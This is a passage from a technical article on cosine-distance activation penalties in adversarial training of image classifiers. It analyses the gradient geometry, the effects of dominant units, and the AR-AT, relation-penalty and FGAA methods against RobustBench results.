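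These figures describe networks before training. For a trained classifier, the simplest way to find the baseline is to measure the cosine between different images' activations at each layer. A designer can also subtract each unit's average activation before computing the cosine. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) explains that independent vectors become nearly orthogonal in high dimensions only after such mean effects are removed.

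### The gradient

Let u and v be the clean and perturbed activations scaled to length 1. Moving h' along its own direction changes its length and leaves the cosine alone, so only movement at right angles to h' matters. The gradient of the cosine distance with respect to h' is

−(u − cos φ · v) / ‖h'‖

The dot product of u − cos φ · v with v is cos φ − cos φ = 0, so the gradient is orthogonal to the activation. The squared length of u − cos φ · v is 1 − cos²φ = sin²φ, so the gradient has size sin φ/‖h'‖. The gradient on the clean activation has the same form, with size sin φ/‖h‖, unless a stop-gradient removes it, as in Waseda and colleagues' AR-AT.

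For example, let h = (0, 5) and h' = (3, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The gradient of the cosine distance with respect to h' is (0.096, −0.072), with length 0.12 = 0.6/5. A descent step with a learning rate of 10 moves h' to (2.04, 4.72) and raises the cosine similarity to 0.92.

The factor sin φ is zero when the two activations coincide, so an attack that maximises cosine distance can't start at the clean image. TRADES adds a little noise before its first step for the same reason. The factor is also zero when the activations point in opposite directions, but ReLU activations never do.

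### Longer vectors turn more slowly

In the example, the step also lengthened h' from 5 to 5.14. This always happens when gradient descent acts on the vector itself, because the step is at right angles to the vector. The new vector is therefore the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are the old vector and the step.

The extra length makes later steps turn h' less, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/‖h'‖ and a movement of a given size turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. The turn per step is therefore proportional to 1/‖h'‖². The step above turned h' by 13.5 degrees. If h' had been (30, 40), which points the same way, the same learning rate would have turned it by 0.14 degrees.

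Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied how much this matters in practice. Self-supervised learning trains an image network without labels, by giving two altered copies of each photograph similar output vectors, known as embeddings. Their theorem concerns two vectors of equal length ρ at an angle φ, each moved by one gradient step with learning rate γ:

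increase in cosine < 2γ sin²φ / ρ²

The two steps together raise the dot product by at most 2γ sin²φ, and dividing by the squared length gives the bound. The last line of the proof needs an angle of at most 90 degrees, which ReLU activations always satisfy. With γ = 0.1 and φ = 60 degrees, one step can raise the cosine by at most 0.15 when ρ = 1 and by at most 0.0015 when ρ = 10.

To check the theorem, Draganov and colleagues applied the gradient directly to 500 pairs of random vectors until the average cosine exceeded 0.999. Long vectors delayed convergence far more than wide angles did. Their earlier workshop paper, *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers, 2024), reported slowdowns of about 100-fold for length and twofold for angle.

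The workshop paper also reports measurements of real networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, a method that only pulls the two copies together. Without weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, the embeddings had an average length of 31.4, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using them was 47.9% accurate. Moderate weight decay reduced the length to 0.81 and raised accuracy to 73.3%. Very strong weight decay shrank the embeddings to zero, and accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Weight decay affects much besides length, so this comparison can't show whether the change in length caused the change in accuracy.

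The 2025 paper also reports two more specific interventions. The first reduced the initial weights. Dividing all of SimSiam's by nine raised its accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 62.0% to 67.2%. For SimCLR, which also pushes different photographs apart, dividing by three raised accuracy from 59.4% to 60.9%. The second intervention, the most direct test, multiplied each embedding's gradient by the embedding's length, which cancels the 1/‖h‖ factor. This raised SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 51.9% to 54.0%, but training failed to converge on the ImageNet subset and with methods like SimSiam.

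The gradient formula follows from geometry alone, so it applies to any hidden activation. The growth in length may not carry over. Training updates parameters shared across all images, so a step that would lengthen one image's activation vector can shorten another's. Draganov and colleagues saw SimSiam's embeddings shrink even without weight decay and attributed this to the shared weights. In a classifier, the task loss also affects the length of hidden activations, and a normalisation layer may fix that length.

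How much a vector's length slows its turning also depends on the optimiser. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2020) showed in *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* that the turn per step scales as 1/‖h‖² under plain gradient descent but as 1/‖h‖ under Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients. Doubling the length therefore makes the turn four times smaller under gradient descent and two times smaller under Adam. They proposed an extra penalty on the squared difference between each vector's length and the batch average, so that all examples turn at similar rates. Anyone using a cosine penalty on a hidden layer can at least track the average activation length during training. If it rises, the penalty is getting weaker even though λ has not changed.

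### Squared distance between unit vectors

Cosine distance is closely related to squared distance. For the unit vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = u · u + v · v − 2 u · v = 2(1 − cos φ)

A cosine penalty is therefore half the squared distance between activations after scaling both to length 1. For the original vectors, the same expansion gives

‖h − h'‖² = (‖h‖ − ‖h'‖)² + 2 ‖h‖ ‖h'‖ (1 − cos φ)

Squared distance has one part for the change in length and another for the change in direction. Cosine distance drops the first part and removes the lengths from the second. A later section compares the two distances experimentally in a transformer.

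Cosine distance doesn't measure changes in the length of the activation vector, which is harmless only if length doesn't affect the rest of the network. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of 2 and has a bias of −3. Its total is −1, so ReLU outputs zero. If an attack doubles every activation in the layer below, the total becomes 1 and the unit switches on, yet the cosine distance between the original and doubled activations is zero. In the last hidden layer, doubling the activations doubles the logits apart from any biases, which is more likely to change the network's confidence than its predicted class.

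There is some evidence that a vector's length carries useful information. Draganov and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 produced shorter embeddings for CIFAR-100 images than for CIFAR-10 images. If an attack similarly shortened activations, a cosine penalty would not measure the change in length.

Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, tested search models that match queries to documents. Training with cosine gave the embedding lengths essentially no gradient. Keeping the document embedding's length in the score raised one model's result on a set of reasoning-heavy searches from 7.4 to 12.7 on a 100-point scale. Cosine did better on tasks where the two inputs are interchangeable, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Comparing two copies of one image for consistency looks more like the second kind of task, so these results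 are only a weak argument against cosine here.

### When a few units dominate

The other weakness is more serious in wide layers, because a few large units can determine the cosine almost alone. Consider a layer of 1,024 units with one activation at 100 and the other 1,023 at 1. If an attack reverses the sign of every small unit, the cosine is

(10,000 − 1,023) / (10,000 + 1,023) ≈ 0.81

In a ReLU layer, activations can't reverse sign, but an attack could switch off all 1,023 small units and the cosine would still be 0.95. The large unit also raises the length of the layer's activation vector from 32 to 105, so for a given angle, a gradient step turns the vector only about one-eleventh as far.

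A dominant unit can make unrelated inputs look alike. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) proved in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* that adding a constant to the same entry of any two vectors drives their cosine towards 1 as the constant grows, while adding it to different entries drives the cosine towards 0. They also compared tokens across pairs of different images in SigLIP, a vision transformer that represents each image patch as a vector called a token. Ordinary tokens had an average cosine of 0.26, while the tokens with the largest activations averaged 0.89.

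Training could use the same effect to lower a penalty without making the network more robust. Suppose the clean and perturbed activations both have length L and a cosine distance of 0.5. Adding one unit that outputs 3L for every image reduces the distance to 0.05. The next layer can cancel that constant with its biases, so every output stays the same, including the wrong answers under attack. Subtracting each unit's average activation before taking the cosine prevents this, because a constant unit then contributes nothing.

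According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every trained transformer examined so far has a handful of dominant units, which are coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical activation. They occur mostly at a single token position and barely change with the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that, in one language model, the whole vector at such a position stays nearly the same across inputs and later layers. The size of the dominant units varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured peaks of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. These units also depend on how a model is trained. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained with a different optimiser and lacks the usual outliers.

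Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, encountered this problem while comparing words. Averaging the vectors of all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random ones, because one early token dominated the average. He then left out the first token. A penalty on a language model could also leave it out, or compare each token separately so that one position doesn't obscure changes at the others.

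The broadest test is *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), which compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text models. In GPT-2, an older language model, one of 768 coordinates accounted for 41% of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. Nine of the models had variance concentrated in this way, and on those nine the correlation between cosine and the correct similarity labels averaged 0.324. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised it to 0.417, whereas removing ten random directions did little to close the gap between cosine and the better measures. On the other ten models, removing the top directions slightly lowered the correlation, so those directions contained useful information there.

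Switching to softmax-based measures would not have helped. On the nine concentrated models, Parupudi found that measures that use a softmax to turn each vector into a distribution, including Jensen-Shannon divergence, scored 0.143 below cosine because the dominant direction largely determined the softmax output. A measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates scored 0.053 above cosine, but ranks have no useful gradient, so it can't serve directly as a training penalty.

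A more practical remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel used this in 2021 to correct cosine similarity in language models. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) credits their work with showing that a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity. However, standardising also magnifies units that barely vary and may carry only noise. Most of this evidence comes from language models and large vision transformers, so for a convolutional classifier it makes sense to check first what share of ‖h‖² comes from the largest unit, which is 91% in the 1,024-unit example.

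### Comparing examples with one another

A cosine penalty can also preserve the relations between images. In *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023) compared the cosine between two clean images with the cosine between their perturbed copies. They had noticed that clean images of the same class formed tighter groups than perturbed ones in adversarially trained networks.

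Their method passes a batch of B images through the network, averages each channel of a late layer over its positions, and scales each resulting vector to length 1. The dot products of all pairs form a B-by-B matrix M of cosines. The perturbed images give a second matrix M', and the penalty is

(1/B²) Σ_i Σ_j exp( |M'_ij − M_ij| )

If two cat pictures have a cosine of 0.9 when clean and 0.6 under attack, their entry in the matrix is exp(0.3) ≈ 1.35. An unchanged pair contributes 1, so the lowest possible penalty is 1. A batch of 128 gives a 128 by 128 matrix, whatever the layer's width.

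This penalty is looser than a direct comparison of h with h'. If an attack rotated every activation in the batch in the same way, all the cosines between images would survive and the penalty would stay at its minimum, even though the next layer might misread every vector. Liu and colleagues therefore added it to existing methods that already train on perturbed images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they reported these results, with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255:

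| Training method | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with relation penalty | AutoAttack accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy with relation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.30% | 82.44% | 46.77% | 47.55% |
| TRADES | 81.86% | 82.43% | 48.30% | 49.39% |
| Logit pairing | 83.95% | 83.33% | 47.42% | 48.18% |

The gains were small but appeared with all three methods, and they were larger on CIFAR-100, at 1.3 to 1.7 points. They may be slightly overstated, because Liu and colleagues chose the checkpoint to report based on its robustness on the test set. With a wider network on CIFAR-10, the improvement over TRADES was only 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from variation between training runs.

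The penalty's effect depended on the layer. Applying it after the first, second or third of ResNet-18's four blocks gave accuracies of 45.91%, 46.52% and 46.36% under AutoAttack, all below the 46.77% from adversarial training alone. Only applying it after the last block improved on that baseline. The second and third blocks had also appeared to help under 20-step PGD, a weaker attack, so testing with PGD alone would have supported the wrong conclusion. The form of the penalty also mattered. Replacing the exponential with the plain absolute difference gave 46.63%, and squaring the difference gave 47.01%.

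## AR-AT: pulling perturbed activations towards clean ones

The relation penalty of Liu and colleagues allows individual activations to change as long as the cosines between images are preserved. Asymmetric Representation-regularized Adversarial Training (AR-AT) instead directly compares each image's perturbed activation with its clean one, and training moves only the perturbed one to close the gap. Waseda and colleagues first posted the method in 2024 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2025. They started from a plain symmetric penalty and fixed it one component at a time, so their experiments give some idea of what each component contributes.

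### Splitting the symmetric penalty

The starting point is the loss

total loss = α · CE(x') + β · CE(x) + λ · D(h, h')

CE is the cross-entropy, D is cosine distance, and h and h' come from a late layer. A ten-step PGD attack on the classification loss produces x', so the attack doesn't target the penalty itself. Waseda and colleagues split the penalty into two parts:

D(h, h') = ½ D(sg(h), h') + ½ D(h, sg(h'))

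Here sg marks a stop-gradient, so each D on the right has the same value as the one on the left but sends a gradient to only one activation. The first part moves the perturbed activation towards the clean one. The second moves the clean activation towards the perturbed one. (The symmetric penalty's gradient is the sum of the two parts' gradients without the halves, a factor of two that λ can absorb.)

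Both parts lower the penalty, but they have opposite effects on classification. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question with a score s, the correct answer is yes, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)). The clean image scores 2 and the perturbed one −1, so the losses are 0.13 and 1.31, or 1.44 in total. The penalty is zero whenever the two scores are equal. If the perturbed score rises to 2, the total loss falls to 0.25. If the clean score falls to −1, the total loss rises to 2.63, and the network is wrong on both images. If both scores move to 0.5, the total loss is 0.95.

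The same thing tends to happen in a hidden layer. The attack constructs x' to raise the classification loss, so the loss usually rises in the direction from h to h', and the second part of the penalty pushes the clean activation that way. Waseda and colleagues give a slightly different argument. In a linear layer with weights W, the perturbed activation is h + Wδ, and nothing in the clean image determines δ. Pulling h towards h' therefore adds something to the clean activation that is unrelated to the image's content.

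### Measuring gradient conflict

Two loss terms are in gradient conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, so that a small step that lowers one raises the other. Waseda and colleagues computed the gradients of the classification loss and the penalty with respect to the network's parameters throughout training. With the symmetric penalty, the cosine between the two gradients stayed close to zero, and over 40% of parameters had conflicting gradients. The share was around 50% in a further test with different batch sizes, so small batches did not cause the conflict.

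On their own, these figures suggest that the penalty and the classification loss are unrelated rather than opposed. Two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs on about half the parameters, and in a space of millions of dimensions their cosine would be close to zero. Training with one part of the penalty at a time gives better evidence. Using only the second part produced strong conflict, while using only the first raised the average cosine from 0.06 to 0.68. The near-zero cosine of the symmetric penalty is what one would expect if a helpful part and a harmful part roughly cancelled.

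### Stop-gradient and predictor

AR-AT drops the second part and keeps D(sg(h), h'). The clean activation still changes during training, because every update changes the parameters that produce it.

The next component is a predictor, a small network g trained to output the clean activation given the perturbed one. The penalty becomes D(sg(h), g(h')). The predictor has two linear layers, with a hidden width one quarter of the activation's width, and follows the design of SimSiam, the self-supervised method described earlier. Waseda and colleagues added it because an image's perturbed activation keeps changing even when its clean activation is stable, since each attack depends on the current parameters and a random starting point. The predictor can account for some of that variation, so the classifier's parameters don't have to. With the predictor, perturbed activations changed less from one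 epoch (a full pass through the training images) to the next, and the gradients of the loss were smaller.

The predictor g also means that the perturbed activation h' no longer has to equal the clean activation h, only contain enough information for g to reconstruct the direction of h. The classifier doesn't use g, so its later layers receive h' uncorrected. A low value of this penalty therefore guarantees even less than a low value of D(h, h').

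### Separate batch normalisation

During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts each channel's average over the current batch, divides by the channel's standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running averages of the batch statistics for use on test images.

If clean and perturbed images go through the same normalisation layer, its running averages combine the statistics of both. Suppose a channel averages 1.0 on clean images and 1.4 on perturbed ones. The shared average is 1.2, which is wrong for both. Waseda and colleagues call this the mixture distribution problem, and they address it by giving the network two sets of normalisation layers, a main set used only for perturbed images and an auxiliary set used only for clean ones. All the convolution weights are shared. At test time every image goes through the main set, so the method doesn't require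 detecting whether an image has been attacked.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the penalty on the last hidden layer only and no predictor, the two remedies had these effects:

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Cosine between loss gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| With stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| With separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
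| With both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient alone greatly reduced the gradient conflict between the two losses, but both accuracies fell. Separate normalisation left most of the conflict in place, yet improved both accuracies. Waseda and colleagues attribute the drop to the stop-gradient halving the pull between the two activations. After adding it, they measured a larger distance between clean and perturbed activations, which makes shared normalisation statistics fit worse. When each kind of image has its own statistics, this distance matters less and the stop-gradient becomes useful.

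They repeated the comparison with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and on CIFAR-100. Across the four combinations of network and dataset, separate normalisation alone raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.5 to 6.1 points, while the stop-gradient alone changed it by −1.3 to +0.9. Adding the stop-gradient to separate normalisation raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 5.2 points, but changed AutoAttack accuracy by only −0.2 to +1.3. So most of the gain in robustness came from the normalisation, and the stop-gradient mainly recovered clean accuracy. The cosine between the gradients predicts neither effect well. With separate normalisation alone, it was about zero in three of the four cases.

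The predictor's contribution is less clear. Adding it to the other two components raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 85.51% to 86.29% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.46% to 52.40%. In another table in the same paper, the clean accuracy is 87.23% and AutoAttack accuracy is unchanged at 49.30%. Without the stop-gradient, the predictor slightly lowered PGD accuracy.

### A teacher inside the network

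When Waseda and colleagues switched the finished network to its auxiliary normalisation layers at test time, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. Both tests used the same convolution weights.

Bunzel reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% on clean images, so the auxiliary branch is in effect an ordinary, fragile classifier that shares nearly all its parameters with a robust one. AR-AT takes its target activations from this fragile branch, so it resembles distillation from a teacher within the same network. Two earlier defences, LBGAT (2021) and ARREST (2023), use a separate network for the clean images, and Waseda and colleagues suggest that they work for the same reasons as AR-AT. A separate teacher has its own normalisation statistics, and it keeps the perturbed branch from corrupting the clean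 one. In their experiments, the symmetric penalty also did better when the two branches had separate weights, whereas AR-AT did best with shared weights.

It is less clear that AR-AT makes activations more consistent. Waseda and colleagues measured the average cosine between clean and perturbed activations in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18:

| Training method | Cosine between clean and perturbed activations |
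|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.9423 |
| TRADES | 0.9693 |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 |
| Symmetric penalty | 0.9985 |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 |

They describe AR-AT as combining high invariance with high accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its clean and perturbed activations is only 0.003 above that of adversarial training with no penalty. The symmetric penalty produced almost perfect consistency but a worse classifier. A high cosine similarity also tells us less in a layer where unrelated images already have similar activations, and the comparison doesn't include the similarity between unrelated images as a baseline. AR-AT may help less by making activations consistent than by giving the perturbed branch an accurate target to learn from.

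The later paper *Robust Alignment* argues that although a robust network must give the same answer throughout the attacker's budget, its hidden layers should be free to respond to the perturbation. In its ideal network, moving the input a fraction μ of the way from x to x' would move every hidden activation the same fraction of the way from h to h'. A layer-wise penalty instead pushes h' − h towards zero. With ResNet-18, the *Robust Alignment* method reached 83.69% clean and 47.94% AutoAttack accuracy, below AR-AT on both, although the two papers trained and selected their networks differently. AR-AT's activations still move considerably under attack, so the two methods may differ less in practice than their goals suggest.

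### From a feature map to a vector

A convolutional layer's feature map is its full set of channels. For a CIFAR-10 image, the feature map from the last block of ResNet-18 has 512 channels of 4 by 4 positions, or 8,192 numbers. Like the relation penalty of Liu and colleagues, AR-AT averages each channel over its positions, leaving a vector of 512 numbers.

The average doesn't depend on location, so it can stay the same when activations move. Suppose a channel is zero everywhere except for an 8 in the top left corner, and an attack moves the 8 to the bottom right. The average is 0.5 both times, so this channel adds nothing to the penalty. This does no harm at the end of ResNet-18, because the network itself averages each channel over positions before computing the logits. It can matter one layer earlier, because the next convolution depends on position.

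Averaging also keeps the predictor small. A predictor for 512 numbers, with a hidden width of 128, has about 131,000 weights. With the same ratio of hidden width to input, a predictor for all 8,192 numbers would have about 34 million, roughly three times as many as ResNet-18.

The full version of AR-AT applies the penalty to several layers, with a predictor for each, and takes the plain average. In the general formula, every layer weight w_l is 1/L, where L is the number of penalised layers. By default these are all the ReLU outputs in the last block. Waseda and colleagues compared four choices on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD. The third block of WideResNet-34-10 is its last, so each row uses the corresponding layers:

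| Penalised layers | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 PGD | WideResNet clean | WideResNet PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 86.28% | 51.78% | 88.87% | 52.50% |
| Outputs of the last two blocks | 87.35% | 52.27% | 88.95% | 50.74% |
| Outputs of all sub-blocks in the last block | 87.16% | 52.27% | 89.50% | 51.76% |
| All ReLU outputs in the last block | 87.93% | 52.13% | 90.81% | 52.72% |

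Penalising more of the last block raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points in the smaller network and 1.9 in the larger one. The effect on robustness is mostly too small to interpret. ResNet-18's four PGD accuracies lie within half a point of each other, and AR-AT's AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.47 points over five training runs. The clearest difference is in the larger network, where including the second-to-last block's output lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points compared with penalising the last layer alone. None of the four choices penalises the first half of either network, so the comparison supports concentrating on late layers but does not show how badly an early penalty would do. The comparison also relies on PGD, which was a misleading guide to the choice of layer in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

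The full method also sets α, the weight on perturbed images, to the network's clean training accuracy in the previous epoch, and β, the weight on clean images, to 1 − α. If the network classified 80% of clean training images correctly, perturbed images get 0.8 of the classification weight and clean images get 0.2. This avoids tuning the weights. In the larger network, it also gave a PGD accuracy at least 2.4 points higher than any of the five fixed settings that Waseda and colleagues tried.

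### The full method against other defences

On CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues reported these results for the full method:

| Training method | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | WideResNet clean | WideResNet AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.77% | 42.42% | 86.06% | 46.26% |
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% | 84.33% | 51.75% |
| LBGAT | 85.00% | 48.85% | 88.19% | 52.56% |
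| ARREST | 86.63% | 46.14% | 90.24% | 50.20% |
| AR-AT | 87.82% | 49.02% | 90.89% | 50.77% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.44% | 50.28% | 90.06% | 54.03% |

AR-AT's advantage is mainly in clean accuracy. With ResNet-18 it is about as robust as TRADES and LBGAT. With the larger network it is less robust than both, except in the last row, which adds stochastic weight averaging (averaging the parameters from several points late in training).

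The 6.6-point gain in robustness over adversarial training with ResNet-18 probably overstates AR-AT's benefit. *Robust Alignment* reproduced adversarial training with the same architecture and got 82.92% clean and 46.74% AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs. Against that baseline, AR-AT gains 2.3 points of robustness and 4.9 of clean accuracy. Part of the difference between the two baselines may come from how each group chose which epoch's network to test. AR-AT with weight averaging should also be compared with adversarial training that uses weight averaging. *Robust Alignment* lists that baseline at 83.50% clean and 49.89% AutoAttack accuracy, for a close variant of ResNet-18. Against it, AR-AT with weight averaging gains 2.9 points of clean accuracy and only 0.4 points of robustness.

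AR-AT adds little training time for a method of this kind. On ResNet-18, it took 15% longer per batch than adversarial training, while TRADES took 51% longer because each step of its attack compares the perturbed output with the clean one. Waseda and colleagues note that it is unclear which layers to penalise in a new architecture, and that the method may not work in networks without batch normalisation. Transformers are the main example, since they normalise each input separately and so have no batch statistics to split.

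### Hidden layers against logits

To test whether the penalty needs hidden layers, Waseda and colleagues replaced it with the KL penalty from TRADES, keeping the stop-gradient and separate normalisation but leaving out the predictor. With ResNet-18, this logit version reached 85.62% clean and 48.58% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for ordinary TRADES. The asymmetric design therefore added over four points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

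The full AR-AT is 2.2 points more accurate than the logit version on clean images and 0.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that hidden layers can make better targets, since they contain more varied information than logits do. But the full version also has the predictor and averages over several layers. The ablation version with only the last hidden layer and no predictor is a closer match to the logit version. It reaches 85.51% on clean images, level with the logit version, and 49.30% under AutoAttack, 0.7 points ahead. The choice between hidden layer and logits therefore made little difference by itself here. Hidden layers do allow additions that logits don't, such as averaging over several layers.

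Without separate normalisation, the logit version had its lowest clean accuracy, 80.90%, but its highest AutoAttack accuracy, 49.93%, so splitting the statistics does not always help. The paper also writes the KL term with the perturbed output first. With this order, the gradient on the perturbed output nearly vanishes when the two outputs are confident and disagree, as in the earlier example, and the stop-gradient blocks the rest of the correction. Putting the clean output first might have made the logit version a stronger competitor.

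### Fine-grained activation alignment

AR-AT averages over positions and keeps channels separate. *FGAA* (Kuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether alignment should work on channels, positions or individual values. It proposes fine-grained activation alignment, a module that replaces layers in the last block of a network.

Each of the method's modules contains a linear layer that predicts the class from the whole feature map, so it holds one weight per class for every channel and position. The module multiplies each activation by its weight for one class, which is the correct class during training and the predicted class at test time. Values that count towards that class grow and the rest shrink. The training loss is the cross-entropy on perturbed images plus twice the average of the modules' own cross-entropies. Despite the method's name, the loss does not penalise the difference between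 clean and perturbed activations, so any alignment between them is a by-product. Kuang and colleagues measure this alignment with an overlap ratio, the number of channels active on both images divided by the number active on at least one.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they compared four versions. CW is another iterative attack, which works on the margin between the correct class and the best wrong one:

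| What the module reweights | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 20-step PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 86.24% | 59.27% | 46.56% | 51.70% |
| Positions | 64.31% | 42.89% | 41.40% | 45.53% |
| Channels, then positions | 86.50% | 63.04% | 59.94% | 83.00% |
| Every value separately | 86.19% | 60.84% | 62.18% | 86.62% |

The last row has plain signs of gradient masking, so the 16 points of PGD accuracy that reweighting every value adds over reweighting channels may overstate the gain in robustness. Its accuracy is higher under CW than on clean images, although an attack could match the clean figure by changing nothing. One-step FGSM also lowers accuracy more than 20 steps of PGD. When Kuang and colleagues attacked only the network's final output, PGD raised accuracy to 92.34%, six points above the clean figure.

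They also ran attacks designed for the defence, and one of them shows how misleading the other figures are. Aimed at the first module, it reduced the fine-grained version's accuracy to 38.48% and the channel version's to 40.89%, so the fine-grained version is no longer more accurate under the most damaging attack in the paper. One plausible cause of the masking is the choice of class at test time, because the module switches abruptly from one class's weights to another's and a gradient carries no information about the switch.

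The AutoAttack figures that Kuang and colleagues report are not comparable with anyone else's. Their network's 62.68% cannot be its true robustness if another attack with the same budget reduces its accuracy to 38.48%. Their baseline looks wrong too. They report 56.20% for plain adversarial training under AutoAttack but only 46.78% under CW. The best ResNet-18 on RobustBench trained only on CIFAR-10 has 52.48% under AutoAttack, which is below that baseline.

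Clean accuracy doesn't depend on an attack, and it was about 22 points lower when only positions were reweighted than in the other versions. This suggests that which channels respond matters more to the classifier than where they respond, which mildly supports averaging over positions, as AR-AT does. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* describes a newer module that adjusts activations. The module raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy against a combined set of attacks by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

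### Where these results stand on RobustBench

RobustBench tests published models with AutoAttack and also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under any valid attack so far. The second figure is needed because AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of some defences. It changes the order at the top of the CIFAR-10 list, because the model with 75.28% under AutoAttack, mentioned earlier as the most robust, falls to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. The top model on RobustBench in April 2026 was therefore a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, also ranks it first. The decoupled KL method of Cui and colleagues was ninth with 67.73%.

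The list has no entry for AR-AT, and all the robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counted there date from 2018 to 2024. The published figures still allow a rough comparison with models of the same size trained without extra data:

| Network | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.44% | 50.28% |
| ResNet-18 | Best on RobustBench | 85.71% | 52.48% |
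| WideResNet-34-10 | AR-AT with weight averaging | 90.06% | 54.03% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Second best on RobustBench | 88.71% | 57.81% |

The two RobustBench models come from a 2022 paper on data augmentation. AR-AT is slightly more accurate than they are on clean images, but two to four points less robust. (The most robust WideResNet-34-10 in this category has 58.04% robust accuracy, but only 85.32% on clean images.) Waseda and colleagues rank methods by the sum of clean and AutoAttack accuracy and describe AR-AT as the state of the art in balancing the two. The augmentation method has a higher sum with both networks, at 138.2 against 136.7 and 146.5 against 144.1.

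Extra training images make a larger difference than any penalty in these comparisons. The model in first place trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000. Even a close variant of ResNet-18 reaches 58.50% on RobustBench after training with 100 million synthetic images, eight points more than AR-AT with weight averaging achieves at that model size.

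## How penalty gradients add up across depth: a ten-layer example

AR-AT penalises only the last block of a network, although the general formula allows a penalty on every layer. Penalising early layers does more than add terms to the loss, because a perturbation may grow as it travels forward, and the gradient of each penalty travels backward through every layer before the penalised one. The perturbation and the gradient can grow at different rates, so it helps to calculate them separately.

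### Forward: how much a perturbation can grow

In a plain ReLU network, let W_l be the matrix of weights in layer l. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, give the limit on how much such a layer can enlarge a perturbation:

‖h_l(x') − h_l(x)‖ ≤ σ_max(W_l) · ‖h_{l−1}(x') − h_{l−1}(x)‖

Here σ_max(W_l) is the largest singular value of W_l, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The biases cancel in the difference, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. A layer with σ_max below 1 therefore always shrinks the perturbation, and one with σ_max above 1 may enlarge it.

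Whether a perturbation grows with depth depends on its direction. Suppose each layer doubles its first unit and halves all the others, so σ_max is 2. After ten layers, a shift of 0.1 in the first unit grows to about 102, while the same shift in the second shrinks to about 0.0001. If each layer has 1,000 units, random noise typically has only about 3% of its length in the growing direction, but an attack can put far more there.

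### Backward: ten equal penalties

A penalty on layer l depends only on the weights of layers 1 to l, so its gradient is zero for every later layer. In a network with ten penalised layers, the first layer therefore receives gradients from all ten penalties, the second from nine, and the tenth only from its own.

To see how much this matters, assume that each penalty's gradient has length 1 at its own layer and that each step back to the previous layer multiplies the length by g. The penalty on layer k then reaches layer 1 with length g^(k−1). If all the contributions point the same way, their lengths add:

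total at layer l = 1 + g + g² + … + g^(10−l)

| Layer | Penalties that reach it | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 6 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

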